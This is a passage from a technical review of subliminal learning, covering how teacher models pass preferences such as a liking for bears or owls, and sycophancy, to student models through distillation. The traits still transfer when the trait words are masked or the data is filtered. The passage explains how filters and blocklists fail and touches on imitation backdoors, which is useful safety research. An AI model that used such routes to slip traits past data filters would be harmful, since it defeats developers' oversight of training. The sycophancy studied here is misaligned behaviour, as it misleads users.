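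Writing the preference in the first person ("I've always found bears deeply endearing") produced the most biased teachers but the least transfer. Third-person test prompts gave the same result, so the wording of the prompts was not the cause. Perhaps these teachers raise the probability of "bear" mainly after words like "I" and "my", which would matter less in the student's continuations, but that is also a guess. All of these comparisons used one animal and one small model, and none of the rebuilt sets transferred as much as the original documents. Tang and colleagues take the results as a sign that transfer is sensitive to such details, not as general rules.

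### Keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens

The next experiments limited the loss to the teacher's K most likely tokens at each position, with K from 1 to 1,000, and compared the results with those from the full vocabulary. These runs all used forward KL, and each value of K had its own control students.

When K is 10, "bear" can be in the target only where the teacher ranks it among its ten most likely tokens. The fine-tuned teacher put tokens related to bears in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the untuned Pythia-160M did, but they were still uncommon. No spelling of "bear" was among the 20 tokens that most often made the top ten, and most of the changes fine-tuning caused there involved tokens unrelated to animals.

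Transfer was positive at every K that Tang and colleagues could assess. They excluded the students trained with K at 1 because their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than five times that of the untuned model. Transfer was highest with K between 5 and 30, where it exceeded transfer from the full vocabulary. Each of these results comes from only three students of a single teacher. But Tang and colleagues repeated the test with lions, eagles and six trees and colours, and every time, training with some smaller K produced more transfer than training with the full vocabulary.

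Values of K in this range occur in practice. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses K = 16 in its main experiments because the 16 most likely tokens hold most of the teacher's probability and take little memory to store.

Truncating the teacher's distribution usually makes distillation worse, so it is odd that a student learns more of a preference from a truncated one. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), keeping the probabilities of 128 tokens instead of all 32,768 raised the student's loss on held-out text by 0.11 nats (natural-log units).

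The experiments rule out two explanations for the preference. General damage to the student cannot explain it alone, because perplexity rose as K shrank for the controls too, yet no control's p(bear) reached 0.01. Training on text the student wrote itself is not responsible either. In two other pairings of teacher and student, Tang and colleagues replaced the student's continuations with the real Pile text. Transfer was about as strong as with the student's continuations at each of the four values of K they tried, and it peaked at the same K.

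The loss itself is a more likely cause. It does not rescale the teacher's retained probabilities, but it computes the student's over the full vocabulary. By the general gradient formula, the loss is lowest when the student gives each retained token its teacher probability divided by the total retained, and gives every other token zero. Suppose the teacher's top ten tokens hold 0.6 of its probability, and one of them, "bear", has 0.03. The loss is then lowest when the student gives "bear" 0.05. When "bear" is outside the top ten, the loss pushes it down, but only in proportion to the student's probability for it, which is usually tiny. Truncation can therefore strengthen the training signal in contexts where a bear is plausible, such as a favourite-animal prompt.

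The algebra is certain, but it is only a conjecture that the effect is large enough to produce the peak. The preference can transfer even when "bear" is missing from the target at most positions. It did so when a Pythia-160M teacher trained a Pythia-410M student with K at 1,000. Those 1,000 tokens held 98% of the teacher's probability but included "bear" at only 28% of positions, and the loss pushed "bear" down at the other 72%.

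A small adapter may also fit the probabilities of a few tokens per position more easily than those of all 50,304, which would leave more of its capacity for the preference.

Rescaling both models' retained probabilities to sum to one could help test whether the loss is responsible. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that a loss computed this way depends only on the relative odds of the retained tokens. It has no gradient on the total probability of the discarded tokens, so it doesn't push the student to inflate "bear" by taking probability from them. If transfer still peaked at a small K under this loss, inflation would be an unlikely cause. The test would be imperfect, because Khanbayov and Kurban also found that the student's total for the discarded tokens drifts away from the teacher's when nothing else in the loss constrains it.

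### Removing the animal names

Tang and colleagues tested how much of the transfer depended on animal names by removing those names from the loss, with K at 10, close to where transfer was strongest. They took ten animals, including bear, cat, eagle and rabbit, and listed the singular and plural of each, with and without a capital letter. They listed each of these with and without a space in front, because Pythia's tokenizer treats the two as different. They then masked the 43 spellings that were single tokens and chose the teacher's top ten from the remaining 50,261 tokens.

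Transfer fell sharply but stayed higher than in the placebo controls. The result was the same for lions and eagles, and for most of the trees and colours, where the mask covered ten tree names or ten colour names. Pine was an exception, because it transferred little at K = 10 even before masking and kept most of that transfer afterwards.

Most of the bear transfer at this K was therefore overt imitation. The proportion could differ with the full vocabulary, since a K of 10 discards any signal from the thousands of less likely tokens. Tang and colleagues report masking only at small values of K.

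The remaining transfer is harder to explain. The student's output layer was frozen and the masked loss applied no direct gradient to the logit for "bear", so that logit could rise only because training adjusted the hidden state to fit other tokens.

Some of those other tokens may still have been about bears. "Bear", "bears" and "Bears" stayed in the loss when they had no space in front, because the tokenizer splits each of them in two. They probably contributed little, since words in running text nearly always follow a space. Related words may have contributed more. The mask did not cover "cub", "grizzly" or the names of animals outside the chosen ten, such as deer. The instructions for writing the bear documents also linked bears to stuffed toys, mascots and folklore, and a teacher trained on those documents could have raised the probability of any of these words. Tang and colleagues acknowledge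 that they may not have removed every token close in meaning to the animal names. Madl also found that a preference for a whole class of animal words could transfer through a masked loss, though Madl trained the output layer too in those experiments.

The placebo documents do not mention bears, but the filter that produced them also removed mascots and other references to animals. A student that ends up above the placebo level has learned something from the bear documents, but the control cannot rule out that it learned a raised probability for "cub" or "mascot". Placebo documents full of toys, mascots and folklore, but without bears, would make a stricter comparison.

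There is some evidence that related words do not fully explain the preference that remains in the smaller student when the animal names are removed from the loss. When a Pythia-160M teacher trained a Pythia-410M student with K at 10, the preference transferred well with the names in the loss, but almost none of it transferred without them. The larger student could have copied a raised probability for "cub" as easily as the smaller one, so if such words carried the remaining preference, some of it should have reached the larger student too. But models of different sizes may respond differently to the same words, and the result for the smaller student comes from only three runs. The remaining preference is compatible with hidden transmission but does not prove that it occurred.

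## Transmission through tokens related to the trait

Tang and colleagues removed "bear" and nine other animal names from the loss, but words such as "cub" and "grizzly" stayed in. Raising the probability of those words can also raise the probability of "bear", because a language model computes the logits of all tokens from the same hidden state.

### How raising one token raises another

The logit of token v is w(v) · h, the dot product of the token's row in the output matrix and the hidden state h. Moving h in some direction therefore raises the logit of every token whose row points partly in that direction. The cosine between two rows measures how closely their directions match, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

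Suppose an experimenter masks "seven" and trains a student on a target t over the remaining tokens. To a first approximation, one small training step moves the hidden state by η Σ [t(v) − p(v)] w(v), where p is the student's distribution over those tokens and η is the step size. The logit of "seven" then changes by:

Δz(seven) = η Σ [t(v) − p(v)] w(v) · w(seven)

"Seven" is not one of the tokens in the sum, but its logit rises with those of "eight" and "nine" if the target gives those two tokens more probability than the student does and their rows have a positive cosine with the row of "seven".

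Several neighbours together have a stronger effect than one. For example, if all number words have rows of length 1 and any two of these rows have a cosine of 0.5, moving the hidden state along the row of "eight" until the logit of "eight" has risen by 8 raises the logit of "seven" by 4. Moving it along the sum of the rows of five number words other than "seven" until each of their logits has risen by 8 raises the logit of "seven" by 6.7. With forty rows, the rise is 7.8.

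Rows must overlap somewhat because there are far more tokens than dimensions. Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 248,000 tokens and a hidden width of about 1,000, so at most about 1,000 rows can all be at right angles to one another. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved a consequence of this limit for a table of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. If the table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) exceeds the hidden width by more than one, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good the rest of the network is. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that the limit does not stop a model from making the right token its top choice.

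Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) argued in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that this bottleneck makes some tokens "entangled", so that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. A reader of their post objected that random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are already nearly at right angles to each other. Arithmetic supports the objection, since the rows of 248,000 tokens could be spread over 1,000 dimensions so evenly that the root-mean-square cosine between two of them would be only about 0.03. Much larger overlaps must therefore come from training. For example, "seven" and "eight" fit many of the same contexts, so a model that predicts both words well will tend to learn similar rows for them.

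Some overlap between tokens' output rows has little to do with meaning. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found a direction, common to the output rows, that encodes how probable a token is in general. Two frequent words can therefore have similar rows just because they are frequent. An experiment that compares a token's neighbours with random tokens should use random tokens of similar frequency.

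### Masked tokens in Pythia and Qwen

In a single-author preprint, Madl tested how far a masked token can rise in this way. Most of the experiments use models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The two main models are Pythia-410M, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5-0.8B.

Each teacher was a copy of the base model, fine-tuned to give a high probability to one trait token, such as "seven" or "owl". Fine-tuning stopped early, normally once that probability reached 0.20 on held-out prompts, so that the teacher could still write fluently. The student, another copy of the base model, trained on the teacher's next-token distributions for sequences of random tokens. Madl then measured the probability the student gave the trait token after neutral prompts.

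In the overt condition, a positive control, the student matched the teacher's full distribution, and the trait token's probability reached 0.93 in Pythia. In the masked condition, Madl left that token out of the loss for both models. Its probability still rose from about 7 in 100,000 to an average of 0.51 over five teachers in Pythia and 0.62 over three in Qwen.

After random tokens, the teacher gives most of its probability to the trait token, which helps explain why the effect is so large. Suppose it gives "seven" 0.90, "eight" 0.03 and "nine" 0.02 (invented figures). Removing "seven" from the softmax raises "eight" to 0.30 and "nine" to 0.20, so the student trains on a target that gives half its probability to these two number words. The bear teacher showed its trait much less strongly, with words related to bears only occasionally among its ten most likely tokens.

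The effect is weaker on natural text. When Madl replaced the random tokens with natural text from which the trait token had been deleted, the token's probability rose by 0.15 more than in a control, compared with 0.49 more on random tokens. This is plausible because the context in natural text has more influence on a teacher's predictions, so its general habit affects them less.

Transfer also depends on the choice of token. Madl chose fifty tokens for each of two models by frequency and word form, without regard to their neighbours. Transfer exceeded 0.30 for only 14% of the tokens in Pythia-1B and 40% in the Qwen model, so the figures of 0.5 and 0.6 are higher than is typical for an arbitrary token.

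Names of companies and news outlets transferred too, but only if they were single tokens. The average for masked brands was 0.40, with a range of 0.09 to 0.75 across ten brands and five seeds. The students also named the brand in all their free answers to 28 neutral prompts, while the base model never did. When Madl masked every token of a name that the tokenizer splits, only the first token became more likely, and the student got no better at completing the name.

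Madl also masked tokens from a public blocklist of offensive words, as a developer might when filtering training data. The list has 403 terms, 55 of which were single tokens. Madl chose five of these that had few neighbours on the list (one to five of each token's forty nearest), so the filter left most of the related words in the target. All five still became between a thousand and a hundred thousand times more likely.

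Hidden width does not determine the size of the effect. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma-3-1B have nearly the same ratio of hidden width to vocabulary, but the masked token reached 0.79 in one and 0.02 in the other. Larger Pythia models have wider hidden states, which loosens the bottleneck, yet transfer was generally stronger in them than in the smallest model. These models also differ in teacher strength and general ability, so what does determine the size can't be identified from this comparison.

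Transmission depended heavily on numerical precision. When Madl stored the student's weights in a 16-bit format throughout training, the masked token reached only 0.04 in Pythia and 0.16 in Qwen. Common mixed-precision training, which keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, did not limit transmission in this way.

### Testing whether the neighbours are responsible

The tokens whose logits rose most in the student were the trait token's neighbours in the output matrix. For "seven", these were other number words. For "owl", they included "eagle" and other capitalisations of "owl". Over the whole vocabulary, the rank correlation between a token's cosine similarity to the trait token and the rise in its logit was 0.44.

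The correlation could have another cause, so Madl masked the neighbours as well. In a single run, the trait token's final probability fell from 0.49 to 0.33 with its five nearest neighbours masked, to 0.21 with twenty and to 0.03 with a hundred. Masking equal numbers of random tokens of similar frequency left it at 0.49. In the reverse experiment, the target took only the neighbours' logits from the teacher and all others from the base model, and the trait token's probability still reached 0.44.

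This may also help explain why transfer fell so sharply when Tang and colleagues masked animal names. Their mask removed "bear" and several words that are probably its neighbours.

Madl next edited the output matrix by orthogonalisation, which subtracts from the trait token's row the part that lies in the span of its neighbours' rows. Moving the hidden state along a neighbour's row then has no effect on the trait token's logit. In Pythia-410M, this edit reduced the masked token's probability from about 0.5 to less than 0.001. Transfer in the overt condition stayed at 0.93, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. A placebo edit, which removed the part of the row lying in a random subspace of the same dimension, had no effect. The result held for eight trait tokens and, in one run with a single token, for Pythia-6.9B.

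However, orthogonalisation shortens the row more than the placebo does. A random subspace of 40 dimensions out of 1,000 contains on average only 4% of a row's squared length, while the space spanned by the nearest neighbours contains much more. A shorter row may give its token a lower probability relative to other tokens, whatever the row's direction. Madl acknowledges this problem and adds two experiments that leave the row unchanged.

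One test measures the trait token's logit in a trained student using substitute rows. Rows that did not overlap with the neighbours gave no transfer, and rows with more overlap tended to give a larger rise in the logit. The formula for the logit nearly guarantees this pattern.

The other experiment is more informative because it uses no teacher with a trait. Madl took the base model's distribution, added probability to the neighbours of a chosen token, and masked the token itself. Adding 0.2 raised the masked token's probability in the student to 0.07, and adding 0.4 raised it to 0.13. Adding the same amounts to random tokens of similar frequency left it at 0.0002 or lower. Raising the probability of related tokens is therefore enough to raise that of the masked token, although the effect was smaller than with a real teacher.

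The masked token reached 0.54 even with the output matrix frozen, so changes in the rest of the network were enough to produce this effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) provides supporting evidence from the original kind of subliminal learning, with a prompted teacher. Fine-tuning only the student's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model, strengthened transfer, while fine-tuning only the output matrix had no comparable effect.

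### Geometry and meaning

With "owl" masked, the target still raises "eagle" and other spellings of "owl", which any reader would connect with owls.

Madl nevertheless argues that the geometry of the output matrix transmits the trait, whether or not a person could recognise the neighbours. Random tokens of the same frequency transmit nothing, and some of the tokens that did transfer are hard to guess from their neighbours. Geometry also explains why the student favoured "seven" in particular, which plain copying does not. A target that favours "eight", "nine" and "six" is about numbers in general, but the student gave "seven" roughly as much probability as all other tokens together. The row of "seven" is close to the combined direction of its neighbours, so a change that raises them all raises "seven" most.

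On the other reading, the student learned from the meaning of the data, and the geometry is only how the model stores that meaning. "Eagle" is near "owl" in the output matrix because the two words appear in similar contexts. The random tokens in Madl's controls were far from the trait token and unrelated to it, so their failure to transmit anything fits either explanation. Another of Madl's results counts against a simple geometric account. Among the fifty randomly chosen tokens, those with closer neighbours were not clearly more likely to transfer (the rank correlation was 0.16 in Pythia and −0.17 in Qwen).

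An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying closeness and meaning independently. People who have not seen the output matrix would first judge which tokens are related to the trait. The experimenter would then add equal probability to unrelated tokens that are close to the trait token and to related tokens that are far from it, matching the two groups for frequency. If only the close tokens raised the trait token's probability, the effect would come from geometry rather than meaning. If the related but distant tokens raised it too, the student would be generalising from meaning in a way the cosine between rows does not capture. Madl did not run this comparison.

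Under either explanation, this route is best treated as a separate one, intermediate between overt imitation and hidden transmission. It is not overt imitation, because the trait token itself is masked. It also does not meet Cloud and colleagues' definition of subliminal learning, because a raised probability for "eagle" is related to a liking for owls. If a token's closest neighbours were unrelated to it in meaning, the same mechanism would produce hidden transmission.

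If words related to the trait become more probable in the trained student, that doesn't show whether the student learned the trait by imitating the teacher's probabilities for those words or through hidden transmission. In a discussion of their original experiment, Cloud and colleagues noted that a student trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher might also come to like other birds more. In that case, the related preferences would be a by-product of hidden transmission. To identify the route, an experimenter has to examine or change the training target.

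Madl found further support for treating this route separately in a test on RedPajama-INCITE-3B, a student from a different pretraining run. It has the same tokenizer as Pythia but different training data, starting weights and size. The masked trait reached 0.58 in this student, averaged over twelve tokens, whereas the signal in the owl experiment's numbers had no such effect on a model from another developer. The likely reason is that separately trained models learn similar neighbours for the same word. The route seems limited to traits that a token or a class of tokens can express, since masking neighbours barely weakened the transfer of sycophancy in Madl's paper.

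### From related words to numbers

If "owl" had neighbours among the numbers, its row could also help explain the original owl experiment, as Zur and colleagues proposed. They told Qwen2.5-7B to love owls and looked for numbers that became more probable, including "087". When they instead told the model to love the number 087, "owl" went from a probability of 1% to being one of the model's five most likely answers to a question about its favourite animal. When they told it to love the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%.

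These experiments show that numbers and animals are linked in the model's behaviour, but not that the output matrix causes the link. Readers of the post pointed out that nobody had measured the cosine between the matrix's rows for numbers and animals. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) later did so for 18 animals and 1,110 numbers in two Llama models. Velmurugan told each model to love each number in turn, measured how much it then favoured each animal, and compared this with the cosine between their rows. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Even the higher correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation, so the output matrix explains little of the link, at least directly.

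Velmurugan also copied the hidden state at the end of one number prompt into another prompt, partway through the network. In the larger model, a copy made halfway through the layers already determined most of the animal preference. The earlier layers must therefore make much of the connection between the number and the animal, before the output matrix is applied. These results come from prompting models with fixed weights, and a student that trains on numbers may acquire its preference differently.

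Madl also trained a student on number sequences written by a teacher that preferred a particular digit, with that digit masked. The digit's probability rose from 0.00015 to 0.017, and orthogonalisation removed the effect. The 0.017 is far below the 0.5 reached on random tokens, though even in the overt condition the digit reached only 0.07 to 0.23. Because the preference was for a digit, and 36 of that digit's 40 nearest neighbours were number tokens, the training data was more closely related to the trait than lists of numbers are to owls.

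*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* concludes that the original effect does not require entangled tokens. It attributes transfer to a small number of "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different preferences would predict different tokens. Madl accepts that these may account for most of the transfer through number sequences, and claims only that neighbours in the output matrix contribute to it.

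## Transmission through shared starting weights

Overlap in the output matrix explains little of how training on lists of numbers can pass on a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't require the training data to be related to the trait. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, learning to match the teacher's outputs on any subject tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved, so the student can acquire the trait too.

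### The gradient theorem

A theorem establishes a version of this transmission for a single step of training. It assumes that teacher and student begin with the same weights, θ₀, and that the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ, for example through a gradient step on a loss that rewards liking owls. The student then takes one sufficiently small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, on inputs of any kind. The inner product of the student's step and Δ is positive or zero, so the student's step cannot point away from Δ.

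The proof rests on a linear approximation. Let f(θ, x) be the outputs that the student trains on, such as its logits after a text x, and let J(x) be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights at θ₀. Since Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about:

f(θ₀ + Δ, x) − f(θ₀, x) ≈ J(x)Δ

If the loss is half the squared difference between these outputs, averaged over the inputs, a gradient step of size η changes the student's weights by:

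s ≈ η E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] Δ

Here E stands for the average over inputs. The inner product with Δ is then:

Δ · s ≈ η E[ |J(x)Δ|² ]

A squared length is never negative, and this one is zero only if the teacher's change left all of these outputs the same, to first order, on every training input. For a softmax with cross-entropy, Madl gives the corresponding formula, which has the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ between Jᵀ and J, where p is the student's distribution. The squared length then becomes the variance of the teacher's logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability, which is also never negative.

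If Δ came from a gradient step on the teacher's own loss, it points in a direction that lowers that loss. A student step that has a positive inner product with Δ therefore lowers the same loss, so training on numbers makes the student very slightly better at whatever the teacher's training rewarded.

This argument does not depend on what the outputs mean, so the same algebra applies if "owl" is removed from both models' softmaxes. But setting the target for "owl" to zero while leaving it in the student's softmax makes the target differ from the student's distribution even if the teacher has not changed, and this extra difference can push the weights in any direction. Filtering sampled text alters the average target in the same way, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

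The guarantee also covers only the sign of the inner product, not its size, so the student's movement may be far too small to notice. It applies only to the first step, because the student is no longer at θ₀ afterward.

It also treats the teacher's whole displacement as one direction. Suppose fine-tuning moves a teacher 1 unit in a direction that makes it like owls and 3 units in a perpendicular direction that changes its prose style. If a student moves 1 unit in the prose-style direction and half a unit backwards in the owl direction, its displacement has a positive inner product with the teacher's (3 − 0.5 = 2.5), but the student likes owls less than before.

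The theorem does not cover the best-known owl teacher. That teacher got its preference from a system prompt, so its weights never changed and Δ is zero.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network takes a 28 × 28 pixel image, passes it through two hidden layers of 256 units each, and computes 13 logits. Ten of these represent the digits, and the other three, called auxiliary logits, don't represent any class.

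The teacher trained for five epochs (passes through the data) on images of digits, with a loss that covered only the ten digit logits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher but trained only on images of random noise, with a KL divergence loss that covered only the three auxiliary logits. It still averaged 55% accuracy on real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

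The auxiliary logits carry information about digits because they depend on the same hidden layers as the digit logits. Learning digits changed the teacher's hidden layers, which changed its auxiliary logits even on noise. To match those logits, the student has to change its own hidden layers. The weights that compute the student's digit logits get no training, but their starting values are close enough to the teacher's weights for the digit outputs to work.

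This is full-distribution distillation, because the student receives the teacher's probability for each of the three auxiliary outputs on every noise image. The loss omits the digit logits, which are the outputs that express the trait. A dense target therefore makes a transfer overt only if it includes outputs related to the trait. In an older experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student learned to recognise the digit 3 without seeing any examples of it, but it had trained on all the digit logits, including the one for 3.

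Students that start with different random weights from their teacher do not learn the digits, and in Madl's version of the experiment they stayed at chance. Madl also trained teachers on digits with scrambled labels, and students with the same starting weights learned the scrambled labelling. Students therefore learn something specific to their teacher, which cannot be a general skill at digits that training on noise brings out.

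The student does not need to share all of the teacher's starting weights for the transfer to occur, however. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave students new random weights in selected layers. New weights in one or both hidden layers weakened the transfer, but it returned when the network had enough auxiliary logits. Transfer also occurred when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or when the student was a convolutional network and the teacher was not. New weights for the auxiliary logits strongly reduced the student's accuracy, and new weights for the digit logits kept it at chance.

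The gradient theorem cannot explain transfer between networks with different hidden layers, because these students do not start at θ₀. Brockers and colleagues give an explanation closer to solving equations. Each auxiliary logit is a weighted sum of the hidden units, and the teacher and student start with the same weights for that sum. A student that matches enough of these sums on enough images tends to develop hidden activity like the teacher's, and the shared digit weights can then compute the right digit from it. The result narrows down which shared starting weights matter, but it does not show that transfer can happen without any, because these students still shared output weights with their teacher.

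### Alignment over many steps

The theorem covers one step, whereas Kitkana and Arora trained their students for about 300. At each step, they compared the gradient of the distillation loss with the gradient of the student's error on real digits, which was not used in training. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude. The two gradients were therefore almost at right angles, but on most steps distillation pushed the student slightly towards learning digits. The student learned digits fastest early in training, when the gradients were most aligned.

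To remove this alignment, they then subtracted the distillation gradient's component along the digit gradient whenever the two gradients had a positive inner product. Accuracy on digits fell from 55% to 10%, but the student still matched the auxiliary logits as well as before. A student can therefore match its teacher's outputs without acquiring the trait.

The intervention cancels the steps that would help with digits but keeps the roughly one in five that hurt, which may be why the student's error on digits rose markedly. Removing the component regardless of its sign would be a fairer test of how much the alignment contributes.

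Liminal training, a milder intervention, had little effect. It penalises the student early on for moving away from its original outputs, and had reduced transfer in small language models. Here it lowered the alignment during the first epoch, but accuracy still reached 49%.

Madl used the first step to predict how much would transfer. Madl's alignment score is the cosine between the student's first update, s, and the teacher's displacement, Δ, over the hidden-layer weights:

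score = (s · Δ) / (|s| |Δ|)

An experimenter can compute the score before training the student. Madl varied the noise images in 54 ways, such as changing their average brightness or the shape of their distribution, and trained students on each kind. The rank correlation between the score and digit accuracy was 0.95. The length of the first update predicted accuracy poorly (−0.36), because bright noise produced long updates that mostly pointed in other directions.

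As a stricter test, Madl predicted accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. The average error was about 6 percentage points. Students trained on high-frequency noise, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel, reached 82.5% accuracy, close to the 81.5% predicted from the score. Madl had expected this noise to transfer little because digits have smooth features. Its score was a cosine of only 0.056, so a small cosine can be enough for a large transfer.

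The score is much less useful for language models. Preferences for masked tokens can pass between separately trained models through related words, and the score does not capture the factors behind this transfer because it measures alignment from shared starting weights. The linear approximation behind the score also gets worse as the teacher's weights move further from θ₀.

Madl recreated the MNIST pattern inside a pretrained language model by attaching extra outputs to it through fixed random weights. The teacher acquired a preference for one token, and the student trained only on the extra outputs. In all sixteen sets of random weights that Madl tried, a student with the teacher's starting weights acquired more of the preference than one from a different base model. But the effect was small. The token's average probability was 0.048 for students with the teacher's starting weights and 0.016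 for those from a different base model, and the score's correlation with transfer was 0.53.

### Prompts as steering vectors

A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as its student, so some other difference must take the place of Δ. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the prompt acts like a steering vector. At each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Adding the same vector at every position is equivalent to changing a bias, which is a kind of weight, so a student could reproduce the effect by changing its weights.

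Researchers measured the teacher vector, which is the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B when the model is asked to continue number lists. They then trained a student on the teacher's filtered numbers, with sampled tokens as the target, and measured the resulting shift in its residual stream on the same prompts, called the student vector. The student vector became more and more aligned with the teacher vector during training. For a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1.

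Tests on both the teacher and the student suggest that these vectors cause much of the transfer. When the experimenters added the teacher vector to a model without the prompt, a student trained on that model's numbers acquired the preference. When they kept the prompt but removed the teacher vector, the student acquired almost none of it. Adding the student vector to an untrained model made it favour the animal, and undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of its acquired preference. Results were similar in Gemma-3-4B, though transfer there was weaker to begin with.

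The evidence has some weaknesses. Blank and colleagues used different layers and strengths for different tests, which makes it easier to find a setting that works. In Qwen, the student vector also did not reproduce the whole preference.

This account explains how numbers can transmit a preference for cats. The teacher vector recognisably changes the model's answers about animals, and it also shifts the probabilities of digits in ways that depend on that model's weights. The filter removes only the first effect. A copy of the same model can reproduce the shifted digits by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference.

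The same digits may not be linked to a liking for cats in a different model. The experimenters checked this by steering each model with its own vector for the trait and measuring how well it predicted text that carried the trait. Steering made Qwen better at predicting its own numbers but made OLMo-3-7B worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the correlation between how strongly steering produced a preference and how strongly the student acquired it was 0.75. Steering never produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not acquire these preferences either. Students even learned random steering vectors, which had no recognisable meaning.

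Madl found something similar in the route through related tokens. When the trait token was masked, a single direction in the hidden state accounted for 99.5% of the variation across tokens in how much the student's logits rose. Related words in this route and digits in the other may therefore produce the same kind of change in the student.

### The dispute over adapters and optimisers

Most of the steering experiments trained students through LoRA adapters, and researchers disagree about whether transfer in language models depends on them. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions it can use to change each weight matrix. With Qwen2.5-7B, Nief and colleagues found that students of owl-loving teachers mentioned owls in 10.9% of answers at rank 8, 21.4% at rank 64 and 2.1% at rank 256, compared with 1.3% for the untrained model. They suggest that a student that can change its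 weights more freely may fit the teacher's digits directly, without taking on the preference that produced them.

Blank and colleagues agree that low-rank training matters. When they trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, none of the students acquired a preference beyond the original model's. Training all the weights could still teach a student the steering vector, but more weakly and less consistently. The two groups also agree about the form of the change. In Nief and colleagues' adapters, the strongest single direction recovered most of the effect at ranks below 64.

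The MNIST students and Pythia-160M show that some transfer does not depend on adapters. For larger chat models that learn a prompted preference from sampled numbers, the evidence so far suggests that adapters make a large difference.

The disagreement over optimisers is sharper. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so weights with large gradients do not dominate the update. Blank and colleagues found that students trained with plain SGD reached a similarly low loss but did not acquire the trait. They attribute this to a small fraction of adapter weights with very large gradients, which outweigh a weak but consistent push along the teacher vector.

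The preference transferred under SGD when each weight had its own learning rate, copied from an earlier Adam run. It also transferred when the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients were frozen and the rest shared one learning rate. Transfer therefore doesn't require Adam's running adjustments, provided that something limits the updates to the weights with the largest gradients.

Nief and colleagues, however, report that training Qwen2.5-7B with SGD or Muon, another optimiser, transmitted preferences about as well as training with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Blank and colleagues could not replicate the SGD result with the same settings. The two groups also got different results on Llama-3.1-8B. Blank and colleagues found transfer with adapters and an adaptive optimiser, while Nief and colleagues saw almost none.

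Chance may explain some of this. Nief and colleagues found that the strength of transfer varied much more with the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers than with the seed used to train the student. Both groups could rule out this explanation by training on the same several sets of numbers and trying a range of learning rates for SGD.

The gradient theorem concerns plain gradient descent, and transfer on MNIST does occur under SGD. But the theorem guarantees only the direction of the first step, which is little help in predicting whether a large model will acquire a noticeable preference. The guarantee also does not extend to Adam, because rescaling each weight's step separately can turn a positive inner product with Δ into a negative one. Training only an adapter can have the same effect if the teacher changed other weights.

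### Sycophancy with the agreement words masked

Madl tested a more complex trait, sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's claims whether or not they are true. For the teacher, Madl fine-tuned a copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model, to agree with factual claims and to answer neutrally when there was no claim. Madl then trained the student, another copy of Gemma-3-1B, on the teacher's token probabilities after prompts with new claims. Madl masked the words that mark agreement or correction, such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong".

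A student could seem sycophantic just because it says "yes" more often to everything. Madl therefore measured how much the student's agreement with false claims increased and subtracted the increase for true claims. With masking, transfer was 0.63 of the teacher's effect, averaged over three seeds. Without masking, it was 0.77, but the student also became much more likely to use agreement words when the prompt contained no claim.

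Related words do not seem to carry this trait. Masking the neighbours of the agreement and correction words lowered transfer only to 0.59, whereas masking neighbours nearly eliminated transfer of single-token preferences. Masking up to a thousand of the tokens that best predicted the teacher's stance, along with their neighbours, did not eliminate transfer of the trait either.

Madl found the change in the body of the network, meaning all the weights except the output matrix. Training only the body gave a transfer of 0.66, compared with 0.08 for training only the output matrix, or 0.21 with more steps. A trained student's body combined with the original output matrix kept the sycophancy, while the original body combined with the trained output matrix had essentially none. Token preferences also transfer when the output matrix is frozen, so this test alone does not separate the two kinds of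 trait. The results were similar in Qwen2.5-3B, for a teacher that contradicted users, and for a harmless imitation of a backdoor, but the sycophancy tests used only about 20 facts.

It is doubtful whether this was hidden transmission. The prompts contained factual claims, so the training data covered the situation in which sycophancy appears. A teacher that accepts a false claim may repeat its details. For example, if a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a sycophantic teacher may raise the probability of "Sydney". A fixed list of masked words could miss many such tokens.

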